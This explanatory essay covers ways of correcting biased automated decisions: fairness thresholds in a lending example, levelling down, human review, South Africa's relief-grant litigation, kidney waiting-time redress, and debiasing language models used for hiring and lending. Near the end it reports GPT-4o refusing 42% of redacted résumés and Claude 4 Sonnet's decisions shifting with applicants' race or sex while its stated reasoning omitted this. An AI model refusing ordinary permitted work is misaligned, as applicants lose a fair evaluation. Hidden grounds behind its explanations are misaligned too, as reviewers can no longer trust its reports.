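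The choice depends on the lender's costs. If the lender lost 2 units on each default instead of 3, lending more to group B would cost 8.1 units and lending less to group A would cost 8.7, so the same optimiser would increase lending to group B.

Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie on or below both curves. The most profitable such point is where the curves cross, at a false positive rate of 7.4% and a true positive rate of 48.3%. To reach it, the lender approves a random 78% of group A's High band, all of group B's High band and a random 12% of group B's Mid band.

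| Rule | Change in loans | True positive rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve High | None | 62.1%, 42.9% | 9.5%, 3.4% | 36.0 |
| Equal opportunity by raising B | 16 more in B | 62.1%, 62.1% | 9.5%, 17.4% | 19.9 |
| Equal opportunity by lowering A | 12 fewer in A | 42.9%, 42.9% | 6.6%, 3.4% | 28.6 |
| Equalised odds | 9 fewer in A, 5 more in B | 48.3%, 48.3% | 7.4%, 7.4% | 26.1 |

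The lender may also accept a small remaining gap in error rates. Cruz and Hardt show how to find the best thresholds for any permitted gap. If the lender allowed five points between the true positive rates, it could refuse nine people in group A instead of 12, at a cost of 5.5 units.

If a vendor supplied only "approve" or "refuse", and not the scores, the lender couldn't tell group B's Mid applicants from its Low ones. To find eight more people who would repay, it would have to approve about 27 of the 80 refused applicants at random. Raising group B would then cost 48 units, three times as much as with scores. An organisation negotiating with a vendor should therefore ask for the scores even if it has no immediate plan to adjust them.

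Hardt and colleagues calculated the cost of each fairness measure on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with separate thresholds for four racial groups. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum possible profit. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. These figures are useful mainly for comparing the measures, because the researchers counted someone as a defaulter if they fell 90 days behind on any account, which is much more common than defaulting on a particular new loan.

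Equalised odds is expensive for the lender because it has to treat every group's scores as no more informative than those of the group that is hardest to predict. In the credit data, this made loans slightly harder to get for creditworthy people in every group. Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in the lender's expense, because it gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions for the groups it understands least. They advise investing in better features and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer possible.

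People also belong to several groups at once, and setting a separate threshold for every combination of race, sex and age would soon leave too few cases in each. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that, for a variety of fairness measures, the best rule is still a threshold and depends on only one adjustable number per group, even when the groups overlap.

Group-specific thresholds require the organisation to know each person's group when it makes the decision, and the law may forbid using that information. Zuo, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD*, avoid this requirement by editing the weights of a trained neural network so that the outputs of one layer have a similar average and spread in both groups. The edited network doesn't need anyone's group as an input. However, a vendor's customer usually has no access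 to the weights, so this method lacks one of post-processing's main advantages, which is that it can be used without access to the model's internals.

### Decisions by lottery

Approving a random share of a score band means that applicants with identical files can get different answers, as with Agarwal and colleagues' mix of models. Someone who loses the draw learns nothing that would help next time, and the draw is the only reason the lender can give for the refusal. Critics consider such decisions arbitrary.

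Hardt and colleagues show that if scores vary continuously, equal opportunity needs only one fixed threshold per group and no lottery. The lending example needed a lottery only because it had just three bands. Equalised odds usually does need one, because the groups' curves may not cross anywhere useful. In that case a group can have two thresholds, where people above both are approved, people below both are refused and people in between enter a lottery. Several pairs of thresholds can give the same error rates, and in the credit study the researchers chose the pair with the fewest people between them.

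A defender of lotteries can reply that fixed thresholds are somewhat arbitrary too. With a 75% cutoff, an applicant who scores 75.1% gets a loan and one who scores 74.9% doesn't, although few models are precise enough to justify the distinction. A lottery at least gives people with the same score the same chance.

This reply works well for group B's Mid applicants, who each get a 40% chance of a loan they wouldn't otherwise get. It is much less convincing for group A's High applicants, 90% of whom the model predicts will repay. Each of them faces a 31% chance of refusal for a reason unrelated to their own finances. But they would reasonably object to the decision to refuse 12 of them, and choosing the 12 in some other way wouldn't answer that objection.

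A lender that uses a lottery should also record each applicant's first draw and keep to it. Otherwise, someone with a 40% chance of success could raise it to 78% by applying up to three times.

### Levelling down

If the lender refuses 12 people in group A who look creditworthy, the gap in true positive rates disappears, and an audit that reports only the gap will record a success. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) objects that corrections often achieve equality this way, by making one group worse off without helping anyone else.

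They argue that this is a natural result of how developers state the problem. A requirement for equal rates doesn't specify what the rates should be, so even approving nobody would meet it. Developers usually choose the most accurate model whose rates are equal enough. Accuracy falls least when the changes affect the cases the model is least sure about, and both groups contain such cases. The optimiser therefore reverses some refusals in the worse-off group and some approvals in the better-off one.

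This also happens with other corrections, though post-processing makes it easy to see. Mittelstadt and colleagues used slightly larger decision trees than usual to run the introductory example for Fairlearn, a toolkit that includes Agarwal and colleagues' training method. Under all three fairness measures they tried, the better-off group's rate fell as the other group's rose. They saw the same pattern in an example from IBM's toolkit that reweighs the training data.

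The objection is most serious when the model provides a benefit that isn't scarce. Suppose a cancer-screening model misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Developers first lower the threshold for Black patients until they think the harm from extra false alarms would outweigh the benefit of catching more cancers. They can close any remaining gap by missing more cancers in white patients, but this doesn't help Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that such a policy can stigmatise the group it is meant to help and weaken solidarity between groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases in which fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

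Levelling down also weakens Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives. They say the burden of poor predictions moves from the applicants to the lender, which can improve the predictions. But when the lender equalises rates by lowering group A's rate, creditworthy applicants in group A bear part of that burden.

A loss for one group is easier to justify when it makes another group's gain possible. Suppose the lender has money for only 60 loans. It can equalise the true positive rates at 51.2% by moving seven loans from group A's High band to group B's Mid band. Profit falls by 11.2 units, but each loan withdrawn from group A now goes to someone in group B. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be legitimate when a group's advantage is unjustified and the resource is scarce. Their example is college sport, where men's teams have historically received far more money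 than women's and few colleges could afford to fund everyone at the men's level.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept levelling down as a form of protest. Benton County, Oregon, once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry, hoping to speed up the extension of marriage to them. A developer could similarly hold back a model's performance for the better-off group until the model works acceptably for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues think levelling down in machine learning rarely has this justification, because most developers don't notice they are doing it.

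### Requiring minimum rates instead of equality

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of equal rates. Unless resources are limited, lowering group A's rate does not help group B reach the minimum, so this requirement does not lead an optimiser to do so.

If the lender requires a true positive rate of at least 62.1% in each group, it has to raise group B's rate, which costs 16.1 units. A minimum of 50% would cost only 6 units. To meet it, the lender makes six more loans in group B, three of them to creditworthy people who repay. This costs less than levelling down, which would lose 7.4 units, and more creditworthy people get loans. But it leaves a gap of 12.1 points between the groups, so a lender judged only on equality would still choose levelling down, even though it is the worse policy.

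Mittelstadt and colleagues tried this on the Adult census data. As they raised the minimum share of positive predictions, the women's rate rose until it matched the men's, and then both rates rose together. A more modest minimum gave women the same rate as ordinary demographic parity did, without reducing the men's rate, and was more accurate overall. Raising the minimum until the rates were equal reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. These results come from the data used to fit the thresholds, because graphs of unseen data were too noisy to read clearly, so they don't establish how reliably a minimum would hold for new people.

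A minimum true positive rate also has problems. Somebody has to choose the number, and a low one can leave a large gap in place. Approving everyone satisfies any minimum, so the requirement also needs a limit on costs or false positives. False positives can also hurt the people they affect, as with the unnecessary lung scans that Coots and colleagues warn about. Half of the extra borrowers in group B would default, which could leave them in debt and damage their credit records.

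An organisation therefore has to decide which error does the most damage before it chooses a minimum. In cancer screening, a missed case is usually far worse than an unnecessary check, so a high minimum detection rate makes sense if the hospital can provide the follow-up. Mittelstadt and colleagues expect such corrections to produce more false alarms, and call for extra resources to deal with them.

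### Reversing or referring uncertain cases

Some methods, such as reject-option classification, target the cases closest to the threshold. The organisation sets a band on either side of the threshold, then approves everyone in the band from the worse-off group and refuses everyone in it from the better-off group. This is equivalent to lowering the worse-off group's threshold and raising the better-off group's by the same amount, so it levels down by design.

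It also needs finely graded scores. In the lending table, group B's Mid scores are 25 points below the threshold and group A's High scores are 15 points above it. A band wide enough to help anyone in group B would make the lender refuse everyone in group A. The true positive rate would fall to zero in group A and rise to 90.5% in group B.

An organisation can avoid levelling down by reversing decisions in one direction only. The developers in the cancer-screening example begin this way, changing the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". But a reversal only changes which kind of error the model is more likely to make, because it adds no information about the patient.

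Referring uncertain cases for closer review can add information. Suppose the lender's staff ask the 80 Mid applicants for further documents, then approve 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. This adds 32 good loans and 8 bad ones, and raises profit by 8 units before the cost of the reviews. The true positive rate rises in both groups, to 89.7% in group A and 81.0% in group B, which narrows the gap to 8.7 points.

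However, the reviews are worthwhile only if they cost less than 0.1 units per applicant. If the staff approved 30% of the defaulters instead of 20%, the lender would lose 4 units even if the reviews were free. Referral is therefore better than a lottery or a reversal only if the reviewers can learn something relevant that the score missed.

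## Changing the human process or withdrawing the model

An organisation that refers uncertain cases to staff still decides all the others by score. Some critics say the fault often lies in how an organisation uses a score, or in its decision to use one at all. They worry that repairing the model makes a bad policy look respectable and makes it harder to challenge.

*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) uses Rotterdam as its example. From 2018 the city scored welfare recipients for fraud risk, using a model that the consulting firm Accenture had built from past fraud cases. Its 315 variables included a person's neighbourhood and enrolment in language courses, and several concerned motherhood and former partners. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports tested the model and found that the profiles it scored as highest risk included a non-Dutch mother struggling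 for money. The city has since withdrawn the model.

Van Schie and colleagues trace this pattern to the 1970s, when Dutch policy began to tie benefits to efforts to find work. State-funded research from that decade linked single motherhood in Surinamese and Antillean families to reliance on welfare. They think the model continued an old suspicion of migrant mothers, and that the city could have noticed this before launch by asking why each variable should count as a sign of fraud. Their history can't show how much each variable affected the scores, but it suggests why deleting a few of them might have achieved little: officials working under the older policy had produced the fraud cases that the model learned from.

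Another of their examples is a Dutch government map that rated how liveable each neighbourhood was, partly from residents' migration backgrounds. Authorities used it to justify barring some people from social housing in "problem areas". The current version leaves out migration background, which a fairness audit would probably count as a success. But someone who objects to using a neighbourhood's rating to decide who may live there would still object to the new map.

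Defenders of technical repair can argue that a less biased model is still an improvement if the policy will go ahead anyway. That seems right for the care-management programme, because hardly anyone objects to giving sick people a nurse. The Oracle Test, in which you consider what would still worry you if the model were perfect, can help separate such cases from those where the action itself is the problem, provided you apply it to the action as well as the target. If you would still object to what happens to the people flagged, no change to the model will resolve your objection.

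### What a score triggers

An organisation can reduce the harm from a model's errors without changing the model or its error rates, by changing what happens to the people it flags. Suppose a city's model flags 100 welfare recipients, and the city has overpaid 20 of them. If the city investigates everyone flagged, the other 80 face home visits and demands for documents although nothing is wrong with their claims. If it instead offers them all help with the paperwork, those 80 lose a few minutes, and some of the 20 can correct an honest mistake before they owe much money.

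A city that makes this change will catch fewer deliberate cheats, so it should first find out how many overpayments are honest mistakes. Afterwards, it should check whether the model misses more people who need help in one group than in another, because being flagged now brings an offer of help. The false positive rate in each group matters most when flags lead to investigations, which harm people flagged wrongly. If staff pass what they learn to investigators, recipients will have good reason to refuse the offer.

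### Whether reviewers catch the model's errors

Many organisations let a person override the model. This improves decisions only if reviewers spot enough errors without overturning too many correct decisions. Of the 60 borrowers approved in the lending table, 54 repay and 6 default. A reviewer who spots half of the defaulters saves the lender 9 units. If the reviewer also refuses one in ten of the good borrowers, the lender loses 5.4 units in profit and still comes out ahead. At one in five, it loses 10.8 units and would have done better without the review. The lender breaks even when the reviewer refuses one in six. Breaking even gets harder as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to find.

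Experiments suggest that human reviewers often fail to improve on a model's decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were more accurate than the system, and to do worse than the system alone when the system was more accurate. Most organisations adopt a model because they expect it to be more accurate than their staff, and review looks least promising when that is true.

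Reviewers can also add their own bias. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked online workers to predict how risky it would be to release criminal defendants before trial, and showed some of them a model's predictions. Those who saw the predictions were still less accurate than the model, and they couldn't judge their own accuracy or the model's. When they adjusted their estimates in response to the model, they raised them more for black defendants and lowered them more for white ones. Online workers are not judges, so the size of the effect may be different in a courtroom.

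*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault caused Allegheny County's child-welfare screening tool to display some wrong scores. Staff who took calls about possible abuse were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information from the call that the tool did not use.

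However, extra information doesn't guarantee a better decision. The care-management doctors also had information that the algorithm lacked, yet they barely changed the share of patients who were Black. They mostly considered patients already selected by score, so they had little chance to find the sick people who had been ranked too low. An organisation that wants reviewers to catch missed cases has to show them some cases from below the cut-off.

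The order in which reviewers see information also affects how well they catch an AI's errors. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some designs made people think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the advice. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs least, so an organisation that chooses its review screen by staff satisfaction may end up with one that leads reviewers to accept more wrong advice.

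These problems get fairly little attention in research on bias. Hashky and Ragan (2026), in *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, examined 100 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 and grouped people's roles in reducing bias as governance, technical or operational. They conclude that technical solutions are essential but need human oversight. However, they included only papers that proposed a way to reduce bias, and they mostly excluded work on human biases such as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Only 18 of the 100 papers came from the three conferences in their sample that focus on how people use or contribute to computer systems. The review is a good guide to where researchers want people to step in, but it can't establish how often reviewers succeed.

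### Oversight in name only

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that weak review can be worse than none. He examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them, so the policies give agencies false confidence in adopting faulty tools. The policies also blur responsibility, because when a bad decision comes to light, the agency can blame the caseworker who approved it and the caseworker can blame the software's recommendation.

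Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review the justification and the evidence before the agency could adopt the tool. This would prevent agencies from adding a reviewer just to reassure people, but it might delay useful tools. Evidence about reviewers in general also doesn't prove that a particular office's reviewers are ineffective.

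An office can test its reviewers fairly cheaply. It can mix in past cases with known outcomes, give some of them wrong scores, and count how many wrong scores the reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they overturn. It can also send a random half of live cases to review and compare the results with those of the other half. If reviewers almost never override the model, the office should find out whether the model is nearly always right or whether staff lack the time or authority to disagree.

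### Reasons and appeals

The person affected often knows what the model missed. Appeals let them supply that information with little extra work for staff, who need to review only the contested cases. But appeals work only if the refusal includes a reason specific enough to answer and the appellant can submit new evidence. An applicant who is told "your bank account received R700 in June" can explain where the money came from, which they couldn't do if told only "you did not meet the criteria." Some people will give up or never learn that they can appeal, so the number of appeals is a poor measure of the number of errors.

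South Africa's relief-grant system lacked some of these features. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 a month, about $23. The social security agency checks each applicant against government databases, including tax and unemployment insurance records, and then asks banks how much money the applicant received. Anyone who received more than R624 in the month fails the check. The system uses fixed rules rather than a trained model, but it also turns records into decisions about millions of people.

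Two non-profit organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ) and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules in court. The judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) records the effect of new regulations that, from April 2022, made applications online-only and lowered the income limit from R595 to R350. Applications fell from over 15.8 million in March to just over 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was about 69% in both months. An audit of how the software treated applications might have found nothing unusual, because the missing people had not applied.

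A later settlement raised the limit to R624. In January 2025, Twala declared both the database checks and the bank checks invalid. All parties accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on them long after their circumstances had changed. The bank check treated every deposit as income. A woman with no earnings who borrows R400 and receives R300 on behalf of a neighbour would fail it, although none of the money is hers to live on. Raising the limit would admit her, but also people who earn R700 every month, and better software couldn't reliably distinguish her from them using the amounts alone.

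She could have explained the deposits on appeal, but the regulations barred any evidence she had not submitted with her application. The government conceded in court that this was too narrow.

Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards against fraud, but objected that the government was using the grant's safeguards to limit the number of recipients. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people qualified but budgeted for 10.5 million. The Treasury said that not counting loans and gifts as income could cost up to R60 billion a year, when the grant's whole budget was R33.6 billion. Twala found the cost estimates highly speculative. Even if they are right, an outdated database entry is an arbitrary way to decide who goes without the grant.

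The order made several changes that no adjustment to the software could have made:

- People may apply at the agency's offices as well as online.
- "Income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means regular money that the person has a legal right to receive.
- Applicants may submit new evidence on appeal.
- The government must plan to raise both the grant and the income limit.

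The applicants had suggested the milder step of having the agency ignore the bank check's results until it fixed the faults, but the judge struck the check down. That leaves the agency with applicants' own declarations and a questionnaire. The Treasury warned that without a bank check the grant would in effect go to everyone.

None of this has taken effect. According to allAfrica, the judge granted leave to appeal because the case was complex and serious. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard it on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled three months later, as Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. About 8 million people receive the grant. The monthly bank checks continue, and IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) reports that the Treasury is pressing the agency to extend similar checks to grants for children, older people and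 people with disabilities.

The government's most practical argument on appeal is that the system is too large for human processing. Its lawyer said that processing about 15 million people this way would bring "administrative paralysis", according to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*. At ten minutes a case, reviewing all 15 million every month would take about 15,600 full-time staff. But about 8.5 million of them already receive the grant. If a tenth of the other 6.5 million contested their refusal each month, reviewing those cases at the same rate would take about 680 staff. Scale is a good reason to automate approvals, but a weaker reason to refuse to hear from people who are rejected.

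The government also says that people can appeal if a database is out of date. The applicants told the court that the databases wrongly exclude people 33% of the time and that 99% of appeals fail (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These are one side's figures, and a 99% failure rate could mean either that nearly all refusals are right or that appeals repeat the original check. If appeals consider no new evidence, we can't tell from their results which is true.

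In *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley reads the judgment as a demand for monitoring, not as a ban on automated decisions. That fits the judge's reasoning, which was based on how these particular checks affected eligible people.

### Suspending a model

Suspending a model is the fastest way to stop it doing further harm, and it can be done before anyone knows the cause. It suits cases where the harm is serious and the organisation can't explain it, or where a correction has already failed. Amsterdam stopped its welfare pilot after a correction failed.

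An organisation that withdraws a model has to decide cases some other way, usually the way it did before. That is an awkward remedy in Rotterdam, because the model learned from the earlier investigations. If officials had singled out migrant mothers, returning to their judgement could bring back the same pattern with fewer records of it. A model at least applies the same formula to everyone, and outsiders can test it, while unrecorded judgements like those of Barcelona Activa's analysts are hard to check. So an organisation should compare the model with the process that would replace it, and monitor that process just as closely.

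Suspension is also easier to promise than to carry out. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers may have no manual process to return to, so it has a strong incentive to keep using a faulty system. An agency can prepare by keeping some trained staff and deciding in advance what error rate or gap would lead it to suspend the model. It can also keep running a suspended model without acting on its scores, and compare those scores with the staff's decisions.

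### Restoring what past decisions took away

Suspending a model or replacing it with a better one does not help the people it has already harmed. The US kidney-transplant system is a rare case where an organisation corrected a formula and then went back to repair its past effects.

Doctors estimate how well the kidneys work from a blood test and facts such as age and sex. This estimate is called the eGFR, and a lower number means worse function. Older formulas included a race term that gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test result, age and sex. Adults on the transplant list start to build up waiting time, which raises their priority, when their estimate falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis. A higher estimate could therefore delay that start. If a patient's function falls by 2 points a year and the race term adds 3 points, her waiting time would start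 a year and a half later.

The national transplant network (OPTN) banned race-based formulas on 27 July 2022, but applied the ban only from that date onwards. The ban therefore did not restore the lost time for a patient whose waiting time had started 18 months late.

The official figures for the following year show only modest changes (Howell, 2023, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*).

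| | Year before the ban | Year after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of new registrations | 29.4% | 30.1% |
| Black share of kidney transplants | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| New Black registrations that qualified through dialysis | 61.4% | 55.4% |
| Transplants to Black patients that took place before dialysis | 11.7% | 13.9% |

Deaths among Black patients on the list also fell, but so did deaths in every other group. The second year includes nearly seven months in which the network was already restoring lost time, so even these changes may not all be due to the new formula.

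The restoration began on 5 January 2023. UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023) required every kidney programme to review its list, notify all its candidates and finish by 3 January 2024. A programme had to document that a patient's estimate was above 20 with the old formula but would have been 20 or below with a race-neutral one, according to SRTR, the national transplant registry. The network then moved the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of that test. Patients did not have to discover the error or bring a claim, although HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* notes that they could sometimes supply missing records.

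In the first six months, programmes completed 6,103 waiting-time modifications, and the median patient regained 1.7 years of waiting time. Howell reports that 491 of these patients had received a kidney from a deceased donor by 5 July 2023. By June 2025, 21,119 patients had regained a total of 51,061 years, an average of about 2.4 years each, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026).

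HealthDay also reports that Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the policy among 181,314 candidates. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy took effect, then declined slowly. The rate for everyone else did not change significantly at that point and then declined at the same pace, so a general improvement is less likely to explain the rise. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes that affected mainly Black patients could have contributed.

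Kidneys are scarce, so moving one patient up the list moves others down. Black patients were 31% of the candidates. If the number of kidneys had stayed the same, their gain would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for the other candidates. The study instead found a rise of 0.6, too small to distinguish from chance. US kidney transplants increased by nearly 10% in the year after the formula changed, which may have hidden some displacement. Patients who waited less because the old formula held others back had no claim to that advantage, but they may still wait longer without it.

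Redress also depended on old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre received a modification. Another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results, and the rest had left the list, already had a transplant or died. People with poor access to care are likely to have fewer old blood tests, so requiring them can exclude some of the people the system served worst. Boston Medical Center, where some of the national study's researchers work, says that centres have also applied the policy inconsistently and patients still face other barriers to seeing a kidney specialist early.

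South Africa's court order, by contrast, would change future decisions but gives no back payment to people the checks wrongly refused. At the grant's current value, each of them loses R4,440 for every year without it.

Other organisations would find redress harder than the transplant network did. A kidney formula gives one answer for each old blood test, so staff can work out exactly when a patient should have qualified. A lender that replaces a faulty model may have several equally accurate replacements that disagree about who should have had a loan. It could delete the old model's refusals from applicants' files and invite those applicants to reapply. Even that would require a record of whom it refused and which version of the model it used.

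## Correcting decisions made by language models

A lender that owns its model can keep old versions and find out which one refused an applicant. Some employers and lenders now send résumés and loan files instead to a general language model that another company trains, updates and eventually withdraws. The organisation writes a prompt containing instructions and the applicant's file, and the model returns a score or a "yes" or "no". The organisation has not trained the model on its own past cases, so it cannot make most corrections to the data or the training.

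The prompt offers new places to intervene, and people disagree about which correction to use.

| Correction | Main argument for it | What the organisation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct the model to ignore race and sex | Costs almost nothing and works with any model | Control of the prompt |
| Hide identifying details | The model can't react to a name it never receives | Control of the files |
| Choose the examples in the prompt | Past cases can guide the model without retraining | A few cases with known outcomes |
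| Fine-tune the model | It can learn from all the organisation's records | Many cases with known outcomes, and permission to train |
| Edit the model's internal activity | The edit applies whatever the prompt contains | The model's weights |
| Use a conventional model | It is cheap, and all the earlier corrections are available | Many cases with known outcomes, usually in a table |

Researchers usually test language models by submitting the same file twice with only the name changed, then comparing how often each version succeeds. This test is narrower than the measures in the lending table. The group-blind lender would pass it, even though creditworthy people in group B are less likely to get a loan than those in group A. Passing also doesn't show that a model chooses good borrowers or good employees.

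### Telling the model to ignore race and sex

Several early studies found that a simple instruction was enough to remove bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began by reproducing that result. They asked models to screen applicants whose names signalled race and sex, and tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to detailed guidance on fair hiring. With these instructions, the gaps in interview rates between racial groups and between men and women were close to zero.

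They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same anti-bias instructions in place, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

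The commercial models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. The others were open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify: Gemma-2 27B from 2024, and Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B from 2025. Mistral's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11 when the prompt included details about Meta. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only "yes" or "no". Asking them to reason first removed these gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% brought the gaps back.

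Gaps of a similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page. Those phrases could otherwise have explained the direction of the gap.

For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who checks the explanations one résumé at a time can miss this bias, so they have to compare decisions across many matched résumés.

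Instructions were also unreliable in lending. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave a model two versions of each of 8,373 US mortgage applications that lenders had denied in 2023. One version described the applicant's actual neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other described a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's finances were identical in both.

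Three of the four models denied the first version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied about 55% of the applications and 34% of their White-neighbourhood versions. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 specialised in finance, also had clear gaps, while Mistral-7B v0.3 had almost none. All but the finance model date from 2024.

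The effect of an instruction depended on the model, and no instruction narrowed the gap in all four models. Telling Llama-3.1 to disregard the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. For Qwen, an instruction to comply with equal-credit law raised the gap from 4.1 points to 6.8.

Some instructions also made the reasons for denial less useful. When Qwen denied both versions of an application from a Black neighbourhood in Illinois, the equal-credit instruction led it to give "other" as a reason in 68.1% of the Black-neighbourhood versions and 41.7% of the White ones. "Other" doesn't tell applicants what they could correct or appeal against. Llama-3.1 began citing credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the files contained no credit history.

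These figures probably don't predict what a bank's own system would do. The models are small, and without credit scores they may have relied more on the neighbourhood. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues also used a chat format that three of the models weren't trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. The study does show that an instruction can backfire, so an organisation should test an instruction before relying on it.

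Telling models to disregard a candidate's name and sex had little effect in a Japanese study. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and submitted each under 12 male and 12 female names. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B (all 2024). On a scale of 1 to 10, résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. With the instruction, the difference was 0.14 points, a reduction that could be due to chance. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

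### Hiding identifying details

Removing the name worked much better in the same study. Hoffstedde and colleagues used software to replace each name with a placeholder, and the advantage for women almost disappeared. It had to, because the male and female versions were now identical. The experiment shows that the names caused the advantage, but it can't show how well the method works when men's and women's résumés also differ in other ways.

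GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted résumés, a new problem that apparently arose because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. An employer whose software treated a refusal as a rejection could turn away many applicants without noticing. A plainer label such as "Candidate 17" might avoid this, but the researchers didn't test one.

Real résumés contain clues to race besides names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to résumés without names. Open-weight models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges also differ in other ways, so the preference alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

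*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that research on nine open-weight models found that the prose of de-identified résumés still reveals demographic identity. *Beyond the Name* (2026), which tested open-weight models on résumés constructed for professional jobs in Australia, notes that a model's ability to infer someone's background doesn't prove that that background affects the hiring decision.

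An employer could also remove colleges, languages and memberships, but some of these are relevant to the job. The mortgage example is easier because the two versions differed only in two lines, which gave the neighbourhood's relative income and its minority population. Deleting both lines would have made the versions identical, and deleting information is more dependable than telling the model to ignore it.

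An employer that hides names from the model should keep them in a separate file, because it will need them to check whether the process still selects one group more often than another.

### Editing the model's internal activity

As a language model processes a file, each of its layers represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. If some combination of these numbers tracks race or sex, an engineer can try to neutralise it. Karvonen and Marks did this in four steps:

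1. Run the model on short descriptions of people from two groups, such as Black and White applicants. At each layer, average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its usual variation (its standard deviation), then scale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction *u* that separates the groups.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
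4. When the model processes a new file, move every activation *v* to that midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

Suppose the two groups' averages lie at 2 and 6 along the direction, so the midpoint is 4. An activation at 7 moves back by 3, and one at 1 moves forward by 3. Both end up at 4, so their position along this direction no longer carries any information about the applicant. The edit leaves the rest of each activation unchanged. The researchers applied it at every layer, for both race and sex.

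A simpler method sets every activation's component along *u* to zero. In early tests, this damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers. The midpoint is less disruptive because it lies between values that the model normally produces.

The edit reduced the gaps in the realistic tests to under 2.5 points in every case and under 1 point in most. Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using invented scenarios with explicit signals of race and sex, but the edit also worked on real résumés. It reduced the gap even when the only clue to race was the applicant's college, which is further evidence that the models had been responding to race.

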